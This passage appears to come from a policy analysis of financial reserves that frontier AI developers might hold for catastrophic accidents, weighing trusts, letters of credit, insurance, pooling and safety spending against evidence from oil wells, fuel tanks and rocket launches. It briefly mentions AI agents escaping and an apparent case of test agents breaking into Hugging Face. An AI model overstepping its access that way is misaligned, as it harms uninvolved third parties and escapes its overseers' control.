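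Counting rivals' promises towards a reserve would also count the same money several times. Suppose each of six developers has to hold $10 billion and promises $2 billion towards any rival's accident. Each could then fill its reserve with the other five promises. The six reserves would contain $60 billion on paper, but the developers would have promised only $12 billion. This is efficient if one developer fails, since the other five can pay the full $10 billion. But suppose three developers used the same flawed technique, and it caused $10 billion of harm at each company and left all three unable to pay. The other three would have $6 billion for $30 billion of claims, so victims would get 20 cents on the dollar. A larger pool would lose a smaller share of its promises. If three of 95 reactors failed, for example, 97 per cent of the promises would still be good.

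Developers that were financially healthy before a catastrophe might not stay so afterwards. If governments responded by halting training and withdrawing models everywhere, every developer would lose revenue while its computing bills continued. Something similar happened to Japan's nuclear industry after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and within about three years none of the country's reactors was running. Japan made the other nuclear operators contribute to compensation, but the government had to advance most of the money, which the operators are repaying over decades. They could recover some of the cost through electricity bills. AI developers have no captive customers to charge, and no government has promised to advance money for them.

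Enforcement would be harder too. A nuclear operator can't move its reactor abroad and needs a licence from the NRC to run it. An American law would be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer whose models Americans had downloaded, so the domestic companies would pay for each other while some of their competitors paid nothing.

A law could require each developer to support its $2 billion promise with a letter of credit or with Treasury bills in escrow, both of which are on the NRC's list of proofs. The money would still be available if the developer failed, and the promise would in effect come from a bank. At 1.5 per cent, the letter of credit would cost each developer $30 million a year, compared with $150 million for a $10 billion letter of its own. The pool would still hold only $12 billion, enough for one large accident but not for three at once.

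## Does the kind of reserve change how carefully a developer behaves?

A reserve makes accidents less likely only if the people who stand to lose money can do something to prevent them. If six developers promised to pay for one another's accidents, the promises would help victims, but the developers could still take as many risks as before. The developer that caused an accident would lose no more than it would have lost without the promises.

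### A developer with $2 billion to lose

Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and its agents could cause an accident that does $10 billion of harm. Without precautions, the chance of this is 4 per cent a year. An automatic shut-off for training runs costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance to 2 per cent. Adding round-the-clock human review costs another $60 million a year and cuts it to 1 per cent.

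The public would want both the shut-off and the reviewers. The shut-off reduces expected harm by $200 million a year, and the reviewers, who cost $60 million, reduce it by another $100 million. But the developer can lose only $2 billion, so the shut-off reduces its expected losses by $40 million and the reviewers reduce them by $20 million. It therefore buys the shut-off but doesn't hire the reviewers. It would need at least $6 billion at stake to hire them, because the reviewers reduce its expected losses by 1 per cent of the amount at stake.

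The table shows how different reserves would affect that decision.

| Reserve | What the reviewers save the developer each year | Would it pay $60 million for them? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | No |
| $1 billion of its existing assets, moved into a trust | $20 million | No |
| $5 billion of new money from shareholders, held in a trust | $70 million | Yes |
| A bank's promise of $5 billion, for a fixed fee and no collateral | $20 million | No |
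| Insurance for losses above $2 billion, with a premium that follows the risk | $100 million | Yes |
| The same insurance with a flat premium | $20 million | No |
| Insurance for the whole $10 billion, with a flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Rivals' promises to pay whatever it cannot | $20 million | No, unless the rivals insist |
| A quota for safety spending | $20 million | Perhaps |

Moving existing assets into a trust changes nothing at first, because the developer could already lose them. The trust matters more if the developer is running out of money. If this developer spent $1.5 billion of its $2 billion on ordinary bills, the shut-off would save it only $10 million a year, and it would do better to stop paying for the shut-off. If $1.5 billion were locked in a trust, the developer would still have at least that much to lose, and the shut-off would save it at least $30 million a year.

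For a reserve to encourage care, the developer must also expect to get the money back if nothing goes wrong. The Hamilton Project (2023) makes this point about drilling companies, which take precautions because they want their whole bond returned. A non-refundable levy would not have this effect.

Insurance can make a developer more careful or less careful. An insurer that can check whether the reviewers are on duty would charge about $160 million a year without them and $80 million with them, before its own costs and profit. The developer would hire them to get the discount, but it would buy this policy only if the law required it, because the policy pays for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. If the insurer can't check and charges everyone the same, hiring the reviewers earns no discount. If the policy also covers the first $2 billion, even the shut-off saves the developer nothing,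 so the developer would drop it. The chance of an accident would then return to 4 per cent, and expected harm would be $400 million a year, twice as much as with no insurance. Economists use the term moral hazard for people taking less care when someone else bears the loss.

Competitors who share the cost of an accident have a reason to watch one another. If five rivals split the remaining $8 billion equally, the reviewers would save each of them $16 million a year, or $80 million together. The rivals would gain by insisting on the reviewers, or even by jointly paying for them, but no single rival would gain enough to pay alone. A developer also may not want competitors inspecting its training runs. American nuclear operators had shared the cost of accidents since 1975, but they set up their joint inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after the Three Mile Island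 accident in 1979.

A spending quota doesn't change what the developer loses in an accident. If the law made it spend another $60 million on safety, it would hire the reviewers only if no other qualifying use of the money was worth more than $20 million to it. Research that also improved its product might well be worth more than that.

### Bonds for Texas oil and gas

The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas, where thousands of small companies produce oil and gas. A producer has to plug its wells when it stops using them, because an open well can contaminate groundwater. Small producers could avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving "orphan" wells for the state to plug. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) measured the effects of a law Texas passed in June 2001 that made every producer post financial security.

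His paper calls this an insurance requirement, but few producers seem to have bought ordinary insurance. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the industry, accepts a performance bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit, and the Texas lawyer John McFarland writes that most operators use a "blanket" bond. A producer must repay its surety, so it still risks its own money. If the producer goes bankrupt, the surety bears the loss, so it has a reason to avoid reckless or fragile companies. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), what a company paid depended on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

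Each producer became subject to the rule when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose a late one. The results below come mainly from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. A lease here is a site that a company has the right to drill, and a blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas.

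| Outcome | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry | Up 5 to 7 percentage points for a year, from about 10 per cent | Before and after March 2002 |
| Output of the smallest 80 per cent of producers | Down about 5 per cent | Producers with and without bonds in the same month |
| Orphan wells per lease, among departing producers | Down 65 per cent | Departures before and after March 2003 |
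| Violations of water-protection and plugging rules, per lease | Down about 25 per cent | Before and after June 2001 |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 66 to 69 per cent, or 51 per cent relative to Louisiana | Before and after June 2001 |

The changes were mostly among small companies. About 28 per cent of the smallest fifth left the industry in the first year of the rule, up from 17 per cent the year before. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7 per cent. Violations fell noticeably at small producers but barely changed at large ones. Some of the improvement came about because the worst companies left and most of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

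The evidence is weaker for violations and blowouts than for departures and output. Boomhower dated those changes from the passage of the law, nine months before anyone had to post a bond, so something else that happened in 2001 could have contributed. He checked the state's other new rules for the industry and found them mostly procedural. Half of the blowout records also lacked a permit number, so he used statewide totals and could not show directly that small producers drilled more safely after the change.

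The bonds were small compared with the possible damage. A bond seller's page, *Texas Oil and Gas Operations Blanket Performance Bond*, lists a $25,000 bond for a company with fewer than ten wells, while Boomhower's rough estimate of the harm from one orphan well is about $120,000. But every company in the smallest fifth had revenue of less than $26,600 a year, in 2010 dollars, so the bond was close to a year's revenue or more. A bond can apparently change behaviour without covering the whole harm if it is large for the company that posts it. For an AI developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the equivalent would be almost $500 million.

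Texas holds only $565 million in bonds against a possible clean-up cost of $37.9 billion, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states, and recommended varying them with the well's depth and location.

The Texas results suggest that a reserve for AI would change small developers' behaviour most, partly by driving some of them out of the market. Texas could lose hundreds of small producers and still have thousands left, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so losing two would noticeably reduce competition and leave more customers dependent on the same models. Sureties in Texas could also look up a producer's past violations, but no comparable record exists for AI developers.

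### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

The best evidence on insurance comes from petrol stations. Their underground tanks corrode and leak, and many of the owners are small businesses that could not afford a serious clean-up. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines do little to deter companies that cannot pay them. Safety rules are also hard to enforce at every station, but a regulator can much more easily check that each owner is insured. The study found that insurance reduced leaks.

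A companion study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), describes the policy change in detail. From the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds. Such funds typically charged about $100 per tank per year, regardless of the tank's age, and fuel taxes paid for the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 Michigan tank owners had to buy private insurance.

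The researchers compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After the switch, leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20 per cent relative to the other two states. That amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, which saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

Private insurers achieved this by charging more for tanks that were more likely to leak. One insurer's base premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, an owner who chose a double-walled tank would save premiums worth more than $5,300 today, while the tank cost only about $3,000 extra. Under the state fund, the same owner would have saved nothing. Some insurers also refused to cover the riskiest tanks.

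The study compares private insurance with a subsidised fund that charged a flat fee, so it doesn't show that insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been. It is strong evidence against flat pricing, though, and AI developers could easily recreate that problem by each paying the same amount into a common fund. The design's main weakness is that only one state switched. Michigan also had slightly older tanks, and all three states had to meet new federal standards by 1998. Owners might have hidden leaks from insurers, but the researchers considered this unlikely, because the penalty for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and anyone buying the site would normally test the soil.

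Fuel tanks are far easier to insure than AI. American tanks had about 6,300 new leaks a year, so insurers had plenty of data, and they could judge a tank's risk from its age and material. They have no equivalent measurement for estimating how likely an AI agent is to escape.

### Would insurers make AI developers safer?

Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, argues that insurers could improve safety under the right conditions. In his account, insurance makes a company less careful by taking over its losses, while the insurer tries to prevent those losses through deductibles, inspections, safety conditions and premiums that reflect risk. The public is safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the lost caution. Whether they do depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market.

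Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. Customers who fear a dangerous product can stop buying it, which already gives the company some reason to protect them, but people who never bought anything from the company have no such influence. Insurers can add less when the harm is small or falls mainly on customers.

The choice of insurer also matters. Critics have documented insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes. Trout therefore prefers a narrow requirement to a broad one with shallow cover. It would apply to a few major developers and cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, would provide the cover. Without competitors, it would not have to cut prices or relax its inspections to keep customers. Trout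 would forbid pure captives, because each developer would in effect be inspecting itself. He doesn't expect this market to form unless the government intervenes.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers could do this for most AI risks, because they largely failed to do it for cyberattacks. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers so badly that they doubled or tripled many premiums.

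Cyber insurers also judged their customers' security poorly. They relied on long questionnaires that missed technical details, and they feared that anything more intrusive would send customers to a competitor. Most set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so companies with better security got little discount. Insurers didn't know which precautions worked best, partly because the lawyers they hired to manage an incident sometimes kept the details out of the record in case of a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped customers limit their legal liability more than their risk. They expect the same for AI and, like insurers, worry about thousands of claims arriving at once.

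Some of these problems would be smaller for frontier developers. An insurer with thousands of modest cyber policies can't send engineers to every customer, but it could send them to six AI companies. Trout's single specialist would also not lose customers by asking hard questions. The lack of data is harder to solve. Reports under SB 53 will help, but filling an actuarial table would take many catastrophes. It is also unclear which precautions an insurer should demand, and a specialist could spend a lot on inspections without finding out.

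An insurer also cannot lose more than its policy limit. In the earlier example, the reviewers reduced expected harm by $100 million a year. An insurer with a $500 million policy would save only $5 million a year if the developer hired the reviewers, so it would never offer a discount large enough to pay for them. Because insurers sell so little cover, they would have the same weak incentive to reduce harm as a developer with few assets.

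Insurance also depends on victims being able to make the developer pay. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a company has no reason to insure against harm it isn't liable for. Compulsory insurance doesn't solve this, because premiums would reflect the damages courts were likely to award, which could be far below the harm. If victims in the example had a one-in-four chance of winning, the reviewers would save the insured developer $25 million a year instead of $100 million, so it would not hire them.

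An insurer that expected most victims not to sue, just as Hugging Face chose not to, would charge very little for the risk. A reserve that paid victims without a lawsuit would put the developer's money at stake even when they don't sue.

Weil and Arnold also oppose safe harbours, which would protect developers from lawsuits if they followed certain rules on transparency and outside testing. A protected developer would have much less reason to take precautions the rules did not cover. Schwarcz and Wolff have more confidence in reporting rules and think California was wise to start with them. The two proposals fit together fairly well because incident reports would give courts and insurers better information, but reports alone would not make a developer pay for the harm it caused.

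### A licence to take risks

A funded reserve could make both developers and officials less careful about risk. Executives might feel they had already paid for any accident, and officials might be slower to stop a dangerous model if they knew money had been set aside for the victims.

Something like this seems to have happened with the fuel-tank funds. States could restrict what they paid owners who broke the technical standards, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that states did not always do so. Owners and legislators had come to see the money as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have delayed a clean-up that the public needed. An AI regulator would face the same dilemma after an accident unless it paid victims first and punished the developer separately.

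The reply to this objection is that a reserve would supplement safety rules, and there is some evidence for this from both industries. Texas already had rules on protecting groundwater and plugging wells, and producers broke them less often after the bond law. Insurers often refused to cover fuel tanks that fell short of the new federal standards, years before the standards became binding on older tanks. The R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* presents compulsory insurance as an alternative to state inspection, but Michigan's results don't show that insurance can replace inspectors. The state had 21 inspectors and checked 30 to 40 per cent of its tanks each year, about the same share as Illinois.

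The argument for relying on money instead of inspectors is weaker still for AI. The Hamilton Project recommends bonds partly because regulators can't afford to watch thousands of drilling sites, but there are few enough frontier AI developers that regulators could afford to keep staff at each one.

The strength of the objection depends on whose money is in the reserve. A developer that has to refill its own trust after an accident pays every dollar that victims receive, so it has little reason to treat the trust as permission to take risks. The objection is much stronger for insurance with a flat premium, or for a pool in which rivals cover most of the losses.

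A developer would have the least reason to be careful if the law limited its liability to its reserve. Suppose a developer with $200 billion faced the same $10 billion accident. It would normally pay $60 million a year for the reviewers, because they would reduce its expected liability by $100 million a year. If the law limited its liability to a $5 billion reserve, they would reduce it by only $50 million a year, and the developer would not hire them. A reserve law should therefore leave the developer fully liable for harm above the reserve.

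## How much could each kind of reserve pay after an incident?

Victims can only be sure of what the reserve would pay, because a developer that stays liable for harm above its reserve may be unable to pay for it. The amount depends on the reserve's size as well as its contents. A law could set the size as a fixed sum, a share of the developer's revenue or research spending, or an estimate of the largest loss that is reasonably likely. Each method has serious problems when applied to AI.

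### Fixed sums and percentages

A fixed sum is the easiest to enforce, because the regulator only has to check one number. But $10 billion is 20 years of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, and less than two months of computing and infrastructure bills for Anthropic. A fixed sum also goes out of date. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include insurers, academics and staff of AI companies, estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubled in four months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in a year. The US government adjusts its amounts for nuclear accidents every five years, and only for inflation.

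In his 2024 paper on nuclear power, Trout suggested a way to choose the number. A company's liability already stops in practice at what it can pay, so the law could set a cap well above that and require the company to buy insurance. This works because the insurer brings in new money. The same approach can't work for a reserve of Treasury bills, because a developer can't put money it doesn't have into a trust.

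Setting the required amount too close to everything a developer owns could make it less careful. Suppose a small developer has $600 million and must close if it ever holds less than $500 million. Losses of more than $100 million would force it to close. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modelled how firms behave near bankruptcy, and Trout discusses their results in his 2025 paper. A firm that mainly fears being bankrupted by an accident may take more care than is efficient, because its owners would also lose their future profits. But if it mainly fears being bankrupted by poor sales, it takes even less care than a judgment-proof firm would, because each dollar spent on precautions brings failure closer.

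Evans and Gilpatric still favour minimum asset rules. Trout objects that such a rule brings a firm closer to failure at any given level of assets, because the firm must close if its assets fall below the minimum. The objection is weaker against a reserve that a developer can spend on an incident and then has a year to refill, but it is still a good reason not to make a small developer hold nearly all its money in reserve.

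A reserve set as a percentage of revenue adjusts to what a developer can afford. A 10 per cent rule would require $50 million from a company with revenue of $500 million, and $6.8 billion from Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of sales. At Anthropic's first-quarter rate, it would have required only $1.9 billion, so the regulator would need very recent figures. The requirement would also shrink if sales collapsed. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test and had no customers.

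Research spending is a somewhat better guide, because developers create dangerous capabilities in research and training, often before they sell anything. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a federal safety law that would use both measures, covering developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Basing a reserve's size on research spending would reverse the relabelling problem, since a developer could hold less by calling its research "product development". A developer that did more safety research would also have to hold more, unless the law excluded that spending.

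Ten per cent of Anthropic's computing bill for research, training and internal use would be about $1.3 billion, a fifth of what 10 per cent of its revenue would produce. Neither percentage is based on an estimate of harm, and no evidence about AI accidents shows which amount is closer to the right one.

### How the United States sizes cover for rocket launches

The US rules for commercial space launches do start from an estimate of harm. For each launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works out the "maximum probable loss", and the launch company must show that it could pay that amount, usually with insurance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility* (2006) defines this as the greatest loss from injury or property damage that is "reasonably expected" to result. For people who have nothing to do with the launch, a loss qualifies if its probability is at least 1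 in 10 million. For government staff and property, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. In symbols, the maximum probable loss for the public is the largest L for which

P(loss ≥ L) ≥ 1/10,000,000

Since 2016 the FAA has estimated these probabilities with catastrophe modelling, a method it took from insurers. The model simulates tens of thousands of scenarios from the rocket's path, the ways it could fail and the places where debris could land. The FAA then multiplies the number of people killed or injured in the worst loss within the threshold by $3 million, so 30 casualties would add $90 million to the requirement. GAO put the average requirement at about $82 million per launch.

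The rules also cap the amount a launch company must show for harm to the public at $500 million, or at the most the world market will insure at a reasonable cost, if that is less. GAO estimated that in 2017 the federal government could pay up to $3.1 billion above the required amount, if Congress appropriated the money.

The FAA chose the threshold of 1 in 10 million because it believed Congress wanted launch companies to have some liability insurance, not because of accident data. FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), a report by an industry committee that advises the agency, quotes the FAA's explanation from 1996. The FAA thought a launch from a federal site had about a one in a million chance of hurting a bystander. If it had used that as the threshold, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and companies would have needed no liability insurance. The committee wants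 to raise the threshold to one in a million, which would generally reduce what launch companies have to insure, but the rule had not changed by July 2026.

Other parts of the calculation have become outdated. The FAA has used $3 million per casualty since 1986, while the government's disaster agency, FEMA, valued a life at $7.5 million in 2020. With FEMA's figure, 30 casualties would add $225 million instead of $90 million. In 2012 GAO found that the FAA had used the same method since 1988 and that no outside expert had reviewed it, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated* (2012). The FAA then replaced the method, but GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) found that the agency's evaluation of the new one did not fully address whether it exposed taxpayers to too much risk or made companies buy too much insurance.

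### Would a maximum probable loss work for AI?

Rockets are a much easier case than AI. Engineers know a rocket's planned path and can calculate where the pieces would fall. For an orbital launch, the company's cover can usually end after about 30 days. An AI model may run for years, and an agent that escapes can reach computers anywhere.

Even rockets don't have a long enough accident record to confirm a probability of 1 in 10 million. The committee counts about 1,000 American launches since 1986 with no injury to an uninvolved member of the public. That record is statistically consistent with a risk as high as 3 in 1,000 per launch, which is 30,000 times the FAA's threshold. The estimate therefore depends on the physics of falling debris, and AI has no equivalent. Baker Botts notes that leading AI labs have disclosed no incident with damage above $1 billion, so there would be no data to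 check a model of large losses against.

The launch rules would also miss most of the harm described so far, because they define property damage as damage to tangible property. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and apparently broke nothing tangible, so its counted loss would be close to zero. Sales lost by shops in the payment network example wouldn't count either. An AI rule would have to include financial losses and damaged data, with a limit on which losses count. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost economic output. Deaths and destroyed property made up only $56 billion of that.

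The process could also be too slow for AI, because the FAA has up to 90 days to produce its estimate and a developer could finish training a more capable model in that time. The biggest problem would be capping the requirement at the amount of insurance available. The best public figure for a large developer's AI cover is $300 million, so a $10 billion estimate could become a $300 million requirement. An AI law should leave out that cap, since developers can use resources other than insurance. Launch companies already can, and some deposit the full amount in cash.

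It would be more workable to base the size of the reserve on scenarios. Trout and colleagues want insurers and governments to develop formal AI catastrophe scenarios, and to use tests of a system's current performance in place of the missing loss data. A regulator could estimate the direct cost of several specified incidents, such as an agent shutting down a payment network or corrupting a hospital group's records. The developer would then have to hold enough for the most expensive incident that testing could not rule out, with a fixed minimum to stop it arguing the figure down to nothing. Developers would dispute the estimates, some of which would be wrong. But this method would probably measure what a reserve might have to pay better than a percentage of revenue would.

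### Three reserves of $10 billion

Once the law has set an amount, how much a reserve would pay depends on what it holds. All numbers in the following example are illustrative. Three developers each hold a reserve with a face amount of $10 billion.

| Resource | Reserve A | Reserve B | Reserve C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bills in trust | $10 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Letters of credit | – | $3 billion | – |
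| Insurance | – | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Parent guarantee | – | – | $3 billion |
| Past safety spending | – | – | $4 billion |

The next table shows how much of its face amount each resource is assumed to pay. Insurance pays nothing in the first 30 days because the insurer investigates before paying. It pays less after a collapse because the insurer has more grounds to dispute the claim and the developer can no longer help to prove it. The guarantee pays least after a collapse because the parent may well be in trouble too.

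| Resource | Within 30 days | Within three years, developer sound | Within three years, developer collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bills in trust | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Letters of credit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insurance | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Parent guarantee | 0% | 90% | 20% |
| Past safety spending | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The total each reserve would pay is the sum of its face amounts, each multiplied by its percentage. After a collapse, for example, B would pay $4 billion from its bills, $3 billion from its letters of credit and half of its $3 billion of insurance, for a total of $8.5 billion. The table compares the totals with the cost of three separate incidents.

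| Incident | Cost | A could pay | B could pay | C could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment and urgent repairs within 30 days | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | $7 billion | $1 billion |
| Claims over three years against a sound developer | $6 billion | $10 billion | $9.4 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Claims over three years after the developer collapses | $15 billion | $10 billion | $8.5 billion | $2.6 billion |

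All three reserves can pay for the small emergency, so a regulator that tested them only on that would see no difference. C would have very little left over, though. If Anthropic had to withdraw its products and pay its computing and infrastructure bills from the reserve, one month would cost $5.9 billion. A and B could pay all of that, but C only about a sixth.

C also falls $0.7 billion short of the $6 billion of claims, but a sound developer should be able to cover the difference from its ordinary accounts. Victims would fare worse if the developer collapsed. A would then pay them 67 cents on the dollar, B 57 cents and C 17 cents, and they would have to compete with the developer's suppliers and lenders for the rest.

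Even if C's parent could pay 90 per cent of its guarantee after the developer collapsed, C would pay only $4.7 billion, less than a third of the claims. The $4 billion of safety spending would still be unavailable to pay claims.

B would gain more from better terms. The launch rules do not let an insurer escape its obligations because the launch company has gone bankrupt, stopped paying its premiums or broken the terms of the policy. B would pay $9.4 billion if similar terms raised the insurance payout after a collapse from 50 to 80 per cent, and $7 billion if the insurers paid nothing.

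### The same comparison at equal cost

Reserve A pays victims the most but also costs the most to hold. Suppose Treasury bills cost 8 per cent a year to hold, which is the earlier gap between the developer's cost of capital and the yield, while letters of credit cost 2 per cent and insurance costs 5 per cent. The rate for letters of credit is slightly higher than before because these are so large. The rate for insurance is about twice the 2 to 3 per cent of cover that Trout assumes as an average for American property and casualty insurance, and the higher rate seems reasonable for a risk that insurers understand so poorly.

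A then costs $0.8 billion a year. B costs $0.53 billion, made up of $0.32 billion for the bills, $0.06 billion for the letters of credit and $0.15 billion for the insurance. For the price of A, a developer could hold a version of B about one and a half times as large.

This result depends on banks issuing letters of credit without collateral. If banks required full cash collateral, the letters would cost 10 per cent a year, including the 2 per cent fee and 8 per cent for the idle cash. The table shows what $0.8 billion a year would buy in each case.

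| | A | B, letters of credit at 2% | B, letters of credit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face amount | $10 billion | $15.1 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Pays within 30 days | $10 billion | $10.6 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Pays within three years, developer sound | $10 billion | $14.2 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Pays within three years, developer collapsed | $10 billion | $12.8 billion | $8.8 billion |

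In every case, the enlarged B is better for victims than A if letters of credit are cheap and worse if they are fully backed. With cheap letters, it would pay 85 per cent of the $15 billion of claims after a collapse. The two reserves would pay the same after a collapse if letters of credit cost 7 per cent a year.

The result follows from how much the developer pays each year for each dollar that victims would receive after a collapse. That dollar costs 8 cents through Treasury bills, 2 cents through a letter of credit, or 10 cents through a letter of credit with full cash backing. It also costs 10 cents through insurance, because the developer pays 5 cents for each dollar of cover and only half of the cover pays out.

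All of B's advantage therefore comes from the letters of credit. If the developer replaced B's insurance with Treasury bills and enlarged the reserve until it cost $0.8 billion, the reserve would pay $12.9 billion after a collapse, slightly more than with the insurance. This comparison understates the value of insurance a little, because a developer that survives has to repay its bank but not its insurer. Part of the premium pays for that protection, which benefits the developer more than the victims.

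The enlarged B would need about $4.5 billion of letters of credit. Anthropic might get them without posting cash, since it can borrow $14.8 billion under existing credit facilities. A small or loss-making developer probably couldn't. So the developers least likely to collapse can most easily get the cheaper reserve. A regulator should check what collateral the bank has taken before assuming that a developer has saved any money.

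### Could a developer buy that much insurance?

B needs $3 billion of insurance, and the enlarged version needs $4.5 billion. Other industries can buy this much. The largest property and casualty policies seem to be in the low billions, for airlines and nuclear operators, and Trout thinks a company that combines several might reach $20 billion at most. AI developers can't buy anything similar yet. The specialist AI policies described earlier cover at most $50 million each, so a developer would need at least 60 of them to fill the insurance part of B.

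Trout and colleagues believe insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030, but only if they work together on incident data, catastrophe models and standards. Insurers normally start with small policies and expand as they collect claims data. Trout and colleagues doubt this will work for AI, because claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then much of it will be out of date. They also point out that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, which supports insurers' fear of thousands of simultaneous claims.

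Their forecast is mainly about the businesses that build and use AI agents. They do not expect traditional insurers to supply most of the money for catastrophes caused by the frontier developers themselves. They suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers, with catastrophe bonds and a government backstop for larger losses. Neither the bonds nor the backstop is close to existing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes the absence of catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted trigger, and says there is little political support for a backstop until a large AI loss has happened.

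Even if insurers offered $4.5 billion, they would be unlikely to keep charging 5 per cent. The FAA committee warns that each extra dollar of launch insurance can become disproportionately expensive as a company nears the limit of what the market can supply. One catastrophic claim could then use up insurers' accumulated profits and make cover unavailable. If the premium in the example doubled to 10 per cent, B would cost $0.68 billion. Enlarging B until it cost as much as A would then give a payout of $10 billion after a collapse, the same as A. Ten per cent is also the bottom of the range that Reti and Weil expected investors to demand for AI catastrophe bonds.

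A lack of insurance would not weaken the reserve if the developer held Treasury bills instead. Suppose a developer could buy only $300 million of cover and filled the $2.7 billion gap in B with Treasury bills. The reserve would cost about $0.61 billion a year instead of $0.53 billion, but it would pay $9.85 billion after a collapse instead of $8.5 billion. If the law let the developer fill the gap with a parent guarantee because insurance was unavailable, the reserve would pay only about $7.7 billion.

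### How much would safety spending have to achieve?

The comparison assumes that an incident has already happened, which is unfair to reserve C, because its $4 billion of safety spending may have made one less likely. The effect would have to be large to make up for the missing money. After the $15 billion incident, A leaves $5 billion of claims unpaid and C leaves $12.4 billion. Multiplying each by the chance of the incident gives the expected unpaid claims, and C does as well as A only if

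p(C) × $12.4 billion ≤ p(A) × $5 billion

where p(C) and p(A) are the yearly chances of the incident with each reserve. The safety spending would have to cut the chance by about 60 per cent, for example from 2 per cent a year to 0.8 per cent. To match B, it would have to cut the chance by almost half.

This comparison counts only unpaid claims. Preventing an accident is better than paying for one, so a much smaller reduction in risk would still matter. If safety spending cut the chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, expected harm would fall by $30 million a year. But victims would bear much more of the harm themselves, because expected unpaid claims would rise from $100 million a year with A to $223 million with C.

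Both calculations credit C only with safety work that the developer would not otherwise have done. A developer with reserve A could also spend $4 billion on safety, by choice or under a separate duty. It would then have the lower chance of an incident and the full $10 billion, but at a much higher cost.

Reductions of 60 per cent are uncommon in other industries. The switch to private insurance reduced leaks from Michigan's fuel tanks by a little over 20 per cent. Blowouts in Texas fell by about half relative to Louisiana after the bond law, though other changes may have contributed. No comparable measurement exists for AI safety spending, so a regulator that accepted C in place of A could not check whether the $4 billion had achieved anything like the required reduction.
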